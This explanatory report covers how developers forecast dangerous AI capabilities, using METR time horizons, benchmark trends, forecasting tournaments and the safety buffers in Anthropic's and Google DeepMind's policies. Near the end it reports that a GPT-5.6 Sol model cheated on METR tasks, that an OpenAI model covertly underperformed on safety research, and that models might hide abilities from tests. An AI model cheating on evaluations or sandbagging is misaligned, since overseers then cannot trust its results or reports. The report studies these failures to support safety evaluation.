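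Smoother measures resolve only part of the dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues' reply explains jumps that come from scoring, but some harm may occur only if the whole attack succeeds. An intruder who completes nine tenths of an attack may do no damage. Pimpale and colleagues also cite earlier work by David Owen, who found that compute predicted total scores across many tasks but not scores on individual tasks. Warning about one specific danger is more like predicting the score on an individual task.

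Other jumps come from new ways of building models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In late 2024, the best score rose from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's publication, when OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. No curve drawn through earlier scores would have predicted that. A forecaster who then fitted a logistic curve to the two scores would have raised a false alarm, predicting 90% about five weeks later, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The comparison is imprecise because the 25% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 was 18.7%.

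### METR's time horizon

Test scores can't exceed 100%, which makes long forecasts awkward. METR avoids this by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, which has no upper limit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check each result.

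METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits another logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean the model works for 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results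 on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, reports that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Among models released since 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and among those released since 2024 every 89 days. The choice of period strongly affects forecasts. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. From there, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in February 2028 at the slowest of these rates, in June 2027 at the middle rate, and in January 2027 at the fastest.

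Recent results favour the faster rates. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for possible acceleration, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR had published the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR released results on a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The comparison with earlier estimates is loose because the task sets differ, but at the long-run rate the horizon would not have reached 40 hours until January 2027.

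Models overtook a narrower forecast even faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures models' time horizon on problems they solve without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that GPT-6 Astra is already at 15 to 40 minutes.

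### When the tasks run out

A horizon is only as reliable as the tasks around it, and the strongest models had nearly exhausted METR's set by early 2026.

| Model | Time horizon | Interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
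| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

At a doubling time of 131 days, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers nearly 16 months of progress. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the other 26. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

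METR (2026) examined how much its choices of method affected the results. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few RE-Bench problems. Correcting errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

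As a check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its results. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task.

A developer can probably rely more on the estimated doubling time than on the estimate of the current horizon, although changing which tasks are included can alter both. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts by people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling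 time of 131 days, an error of that size would move a forecast date by about five months.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether a doubling always represents the same amount of progress. They estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the time people needed. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a forecast for month-long tasks assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way, and METR's older task set had no tasks longer than 30 hours to test that assumption.

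METR has used the trend to gain lead time. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it extrapolated improvements in capability to cover the risks from models that might appear over the next six months. The assessment was conditional on there being no break in the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined whether AI was speeding up AI research inside that company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The pace had therefore changed at around the time the six-month assessment began. The assessment may have left enough margin to remain correct, but a forecaster in November 2025 could hardly have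 seen the change. Outsiders still have difficulty checking the change in pace because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### From a score to real danger

Even a perfect forecast of a score would not show how much harm a model with that score could do. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike research on a system with millions of lines of code. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. It found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of the output than when automatic scoring checks only whether it works.

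The November update included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from clearly below the bar a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

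Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work is enormous. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons and compared these with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks. At an 80% chance of success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the trend itself may not hold for real work.

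These ratios probably overstate the difference. The long horizons were converted from another index rather than measured directly, and some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could succeed at more than 80%. The choice of 80% also matters. METR's fitted curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours for a 50% chance of success but only a little over an hour for an 80% chance. The appropriate success rate depends on the danger. A hacker who can try repeatedly without being caught may need to succeed only occasionally, whereas a model that has to avoid detection for weeks would need to be far more reliable.

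Short horizons on real tasks also don't show that danger is distant. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, at a time when models still did poorly on tasks that need judgement. If both findings are right, models could cross a threshold based on the pace of AI progress well before they can replace a researcher.

Forecasters who agree about the trend can still disagree about when to raise the alarm. Suppose two of them accept that the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. One thinks the danger begins when models can do tasks that take a person a week, so by that standard models have already reached the threshold. The other thinks it begins at tasks that take a year, or about 2,000 hours, and would expect models to get there in about 20 months.

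## The record of human forecasts

A developer cannot predict from trends alone when danger will begin, so it also has to rely on human judgement. People can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new kind of model or a laboratory task that nobody has yet attempted with AI. Since 2021, researchers have asked several groups for numerical forecasts, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

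Many of these exercises compare domain experts with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, often about geopolitics. The experts know the subject but may have no record as forecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

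| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes are closer to one large surprise about AI than to four, because the same general improvement in language models raises every score. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four occurring would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. If the Olympiad result could only have happened along with the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of that result, which was 2.3% by the superforecasters'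 figures and 8.6% by the experts'.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

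This is weaker evidence for extrapolating AI trends than it may seem. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for forecasting a rare disaster in any given year but would have worked very badly for MATH scores. People's accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

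An earlier series of contests, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, had similar results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted events happened. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

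### 421 forecasts for 2025

In the next large exercise, people forecast only about a year ahead. For a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
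| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath result is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI announced o3 and its sudden jump in scores while people were answering. A forecast of 40% implied a twentyfold rise before the announcement but less than a doubling after it.

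On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points below the actual score of 82%, which Claude Opus 4.5 achieved. Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the miss in the explanations a few dozen forecasters gave. Some had judged the test to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract, so their forecasts reflected publication decisions as well as ability. The true miss may be larger, because Anthropic later corrected its grading and raised the model's score.

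Pimpale and colleagues made statistical forecasts for the same date. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the crowd's medians were within four points of the statistical forecasts that assumed strong elicitation. On RE-Bench, the crowd came far closer to the result than the statistical forecast did. People could allow for the weak elicitation behind that forecast, and many who forecast high scores said that companies would optimise their models for this kind of task. However, some RE-Bench forecasts exceeded the maximum possible score of about 1.82, so not everyone had studied the question closely.

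AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

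The shorter forecasting period may explain more of the improvement in accuracy since 2022 than the choice of participants. Tournament participants forecast up to three years ahead, while participants in AI Digest's survey forecast only one. A developer that needs two years of lead time should therefore not expect forecasts as accurate as those in a one-year survey.

### Virology on paper and at the bench

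The forecasts in this record that were off by the most time were about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, o3 had matched a group of top virologists on the test.

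An error of more than five years would ruin almost any plan for safeguards. The participants had less information than forecasters of MATH scores, since SecureBio had not yet published the test. An existing model could already beat the median expert on it, so some of the apparent failure to foresee progress may have been ignorance of what existing models could do.

The same participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. A developer or government might use such a conditional forecast as a tripwire, acting when the condition comes true. But when the institute surveyed other forecasters later in 2025, after o3's result, their median for a similar event was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the forecasters were different and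 the event also covered outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. It still suggests that people may not revise their estimates as much as a conditional forecast implies.

That later group, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, forecast the results of the trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

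| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the result, even though they knew the work best. They may have found it hard to imagine how a beginner would fare. But there were only 17 virologists, and the difference between their forecasts and everyone else's was not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of cases. The groups also predicted only one trial, so the ranking could easily be different for another.

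All three medians for novices with AI were clearly too high, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 13%. The forecasters probably also overestimated how much AI helps, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The medians for all forecasters imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling and the virologists' a rise of only a third. The trial's interval for this effect included all three estimates.

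Of the 65 forecasters who returned after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, and in a trial of the same size, a single participant would change the success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

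The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also made these forecasts before the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that a 2026 model corrected mistakes that had held novices back.

### AI 2027 and Ajeya Cotra

Forecasters who publish under their own names are easier to hold to account than the respondents behind a survey median. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

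The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how the group combined the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. The result for the time horizon at an 80% chance of success also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error.

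*AI 2027* placed a rapid takeoff in 2027. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and by November 2026 Mowshowitz was describing this as several months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam calculated that the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had reported for their own employees' work. These comparisons measure different things, and a developer could use one to argue for hurrying and another to argue for waiting.

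Cotra has been forecasting for longer and came third in the AI Digest survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported being too optimistic about nearly every test score in 2025. The exception was FrontierMath, because Cotra had answered about a week before the o3 announcement.

In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and about 40 hours. By March, Cotra had raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is well above the January median but at the edge of the 60% range, where a good forecaster should expect results fairly often. It is also closer to the January forecast than to the March one. The comparison is provisional because METR changed its tasks, December is not over, and newer models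 are already available.

The apparent accuracy of a forecast like this can also depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The January forecast was about twice the lowest figure and less than a tenth of the highest.

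A larger panel was also too cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's hardest software tasks, so the best models had probably passed all three medians by the summer.

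Cotra also made ten forecasts about concrete tasks, giving five an 80% chance of being possible by the end of 2026 and five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. AI systems had clearly managed two of the five likely tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, writing a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's birthday party, and they seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Only one of the five unlikely tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, had perhaps become possible, and organising a wedding was still far off.

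Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Two AI models did much of the scoring, and their scores differed on the birthday party task. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and noted that this makes them easier for AI than most work.

Cotra's most important forecast about dangerous capabilities was a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. By Cotra's definition, the leading company could then dismiss all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than a quarter. METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. If the year ends without such automation, that will be only weak evidence of whether 10% was a good estimate, because events with a 10% chance usually do not happen.

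### Scores and practical effects

One summary of this record is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate what AI does in practice. The first part is mostly true, at least of forecasters who do not specialise in AI. Superforecasters' predictions were too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and virology. But people who follow AI closely sometimes overestimated scores in 2025. The AI Digest respondents, *AI 2027* and Cotra all predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Cotra was then too cautious in early 2026, so adding a fixed amount to a forecast would not reliably correct it.

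The evidence that people overestimate practical effects is weaker. It comes mainly from one study, the novice trial, which had few successes in either group. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI would speed up software research in 2025, but the AI Futures Project's figures for that speedup are themselves estimates.

By contrast, forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, which is a rough measure of practical use. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that even with the right starting point, the faster growth rates that people had in mind would have produced only $19.2 billion.

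The difference may arise because a company can earn a great deal from customers who use AI only for the parts of their work it does well, while a novice in the laboratory trial had to get every core task right. One weak step could cancel the benefit of good advice on the others. If that is the reason, forecasters should be most careful about predicting harm from test scores when the harm requires a long chain of steps.

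Timing may also have contributed. The biologists who underestimated virology scores answered before o3, and the people who overestimated the novices answered after it. The second group had seen models beat experts on written tests and may have expected too much of them in the lab. But the forecasts come from different surveys, so they do not show that the same people made both mistakes.

### When a company decides the outcome

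Some forecasts concern what a company will announce, rather than a score or a practical effect. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas during 2025.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
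| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |

If an event that forecasters gave a 30% chance happens, that alone does not prove them wrong, because such events should happen three times in ten. Epoch AI still counts the forecast on the weapons question as a miss and concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Many respondents had written that they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help.

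The respondents may have been less wrong about this than the outcome suggests. OpenAI's definition of High included a model that gives people with basic training enough extra help to create such a weapon. That summer, the laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices from the leading models, including OpenAI's. This finding is consistent with a High rating, since a company may raise its risk level merely because it cannot rule out a capability. The respondents may have erred by forecasting what models could do instead of how OpenAI would treat uncertainty. But the trial does not prove them right, because it was small and its participants had less training than OpenAI's definition assumed.

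The persuasion question had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Knowledge about models would not have helped a forecaster answer it.

A company can also declare a threshold crossed later than outsiders do. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as AI progress at twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that the company had already crossed it.

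METR's best estimate was a doubling, which puts the threshold in the middle of its range. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. A forecast of a crossing by early November would have been right by Cotra's reading but wrong by Anthropic's. The actual pace matters more to someone preparing safeguards against the effects of faster research, while Anthropic's declaration matters more to someone who wants to know when the company's own rules will take effect.

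### Acting on a small probability

If each month late is 20 times as bad as each month early, the rule described earlier implies that a developer should accept only about a 5% chance of being late. It should therefore start preparing once the chance that a model will cross the capability threshold before safeguards could be ready exceeds 5%, even if it thinks this is unlikely.

If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been dangerous, and safeguards had needed the whole period to build, the superforecasters' probabilities, though far too low, would have justified starting work on every outcome except the Olympiad, which they put at 2.3%. The experts' probabilities would have justified starting on all four. The 30% forecast for OpenAI's weapons level would also have been ample reason to prepare. Acting on probabilities like these would lead to more false alarms.

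This use of forecasts requires the chance of a crossing within the time that safeguards take to build, which many surveys do not report. A median date of 2030 is compatible with either a 1% or a 15% chance of a crossing in the next six months, and the cost rule leads to opposite decisions in those two cases. Organisers could ask for this chance directly and repeat the question whenever a major model appears. The virology forecasts might still have failed, because many participants may have thought an early crossing almost impossible. But participants would at least have known how close the crossing was if they had seen the newest models' scores before answering.

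## Safety buffers and alert thresholds

A developer can also build its uncertainty into its testing rules without committing to any one forecast. It tests its models at set intervals and responds when one reaches an alert threshold, a test result set below the capability threshold by a margin called the safety buffer. The buffer has to cover the progress models make both between tests and while the developer prepares safeguards, as well as any ability the tests fail to reveal.

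### Buffers measured in effective compute

Two early company policies measured this distance in effective compute. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a fourfold increase in effective compute means that performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as if the developer had trained the old model with four times the computation. Under a rule in this unit, a developer must test more often when its models improve faster.

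Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The safety buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval. Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern, so that training could safely continue during testing.

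In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. It planned to choose tests that it was confident a model would pass while still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the dangerous level.

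The buffer needs to be larger than the interval because a model may fall just short of the alert threshold on one test. Under Anthropic's rule, the next test might come after a fourfold increase, leaving a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5. Under DeepMind's rule, it might come after a sixfold increase, leaving almost nothing. The three-month rule would often prompt a test sooner, but a large training run can greatly raise effective compute in less than three months.

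### How long a buffer lasts

If effective compute grows *r*-fold a year, it grows by a factor of *r*^*t* in *t* years. A *k*-fold buffer runs out when that factor reaches *k*, so

*t* = ln *k* / ln *r*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of a year's progress in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for ninefold growth overall. If growth is rounded up to tenfold a year, a fourfold buffer lasts about seven months and a sixfold buffer about nine.

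| Growth per year | Fourfold lasts | Sixfold lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 20-fold | 5.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 100-fold | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |

The last row shows the effect of doubling the pace of progress from tenfold a year. Two years' growth would then happen in one year, a hundredfold increase, and every buffer would last half as long. If progress doubled, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic, a developer that expected nine months from its buffer would get less than five.

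In the earlier worked example, safeguards took six months to build. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises by a factor of about 3.2 in that time. A sixfold buffer then leaves a factor of only 1.9 for everything else, and a fourfold gap between tests could use up more than that. To guarantee six months after the alert, a developer that tested at every fourfold increase would need a buffer of 4 × 3.2, or about 13-fold. If its tests might also understate a model's ability by a factor of two, it would need about 25-fold.

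A buffer of that size could itself cause a false alarm by the 12-month standard in the worked example. If the tests were accurate and one took place just as the model reached the alert threshold, the alert would come almost 17 months before the crossing.

### What uses up a buffer

These figures are based on steady progress, but a developer may also find a way to get more out of a model it has already tested. For example, a new method of further training might improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in effective compute would. The table shows how much of each buffer is left after gains of various sizes, if effective compute otherwise grows tenfold a year.

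| Gain equivalent to | Left of a fourfold buffer | Left of a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Threefold | 1.5 months | 3.6 months |
| Fivefold | Nothing | 0.9 months |

The fivefold gain uses up the first buffer and leaves about a month of the second. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to complete a full round of tests and decide what to do within about a month. That remaining month could therefore run out before the company had decided, let alone built anything.

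Weak elicitation has the same effect, except that the model already had the missing ability when evaluators tested it. Measured score gaps vary widely, but even a very large one, like GPT-4 Turbo's on software flaws, does not show how much of a buffer it uses up. To work that out, an evaluator has to estimate how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same gain.

In Google DeepMind's early tests of Gemini, better elicitation raised scores about one and a half times as much as the two or three months between model versions did, so it was worth roughly three to four and a half months of progress. If growth is tenfold per year, those months amount to a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, which uses up between a third and a half of a sixfold buffer on a log scale.

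SWE-bench Verified suggests a larger gap. Moving from simple software to the best public software multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by 3.3. The best score of any model took all of 2025 to improve by about as much, a 3.5-fold rise in the odds. By this comparison, an evaluator who used the simple software would have been almost a year behind, which is longer than either buffer lasts at tenfold growth. The true gap is probably smaller, because flawed problems may have held down the top scores and made the year's progress look slower than it was, and because a careful evaluator would have used better software.

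A large enough safety buffer can absorb errors from under-elicitation. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the company's revised policy, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would have been unlikely to take them across. That reasoning applies only while models remain far from the thresholds.

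Evaluators can also allow for weak elicitation in how they score a test. In its 2023 tests of autonomy, Anthropic planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on about 7% of attempts has a 50% chance of passing. A model would reach the alert threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

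Some capability gains come only after the test. Anthropic planned to spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt at these tasks, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. If the price of running the model later fell by 90%, the same money would buy ten times as much computation. More computation can make a large difference, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack.

Gains of this kind are hard to express in effective compute, and the jump in scores that came with the first reasoning models shows how large they can be. In 2025 Anthropic used calendar months to measure improvements made after the main training run, because it had no better measure. It also left headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model in the months after testing, but said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

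The allowance for elicitation can be smaller if nobody is likely to try harder than the evaluators. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this argument about AI research. Outsiders might work much harder than a company's evaluators to get a model's help with a weapon, but DeepMind does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence of how much its models speed up research.

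No buffer of a fixed size can protect against a model that deliberately underperforms, because the model could keep its score below the alert threshold however much its ability grew. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This differs from hiding a dangerous ability, but it makes it harder to assume that a model always does its best. Evaluators therefore also have to look for signs of underperformance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on the subject in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

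### What replaced the fixed intervals

Both companies have since dropped their compute-based rules.

| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Size of buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests every fourfold increase and every three months | Sixfold |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Tests every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning | At least sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |
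| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests after a fourfold increase or six months of later improvements | No fixed size |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tests before a new frontier model's first external release and after important changes | No fixed size |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports on risk every three to six months, with extra reports on much more capable models | No fixed size |

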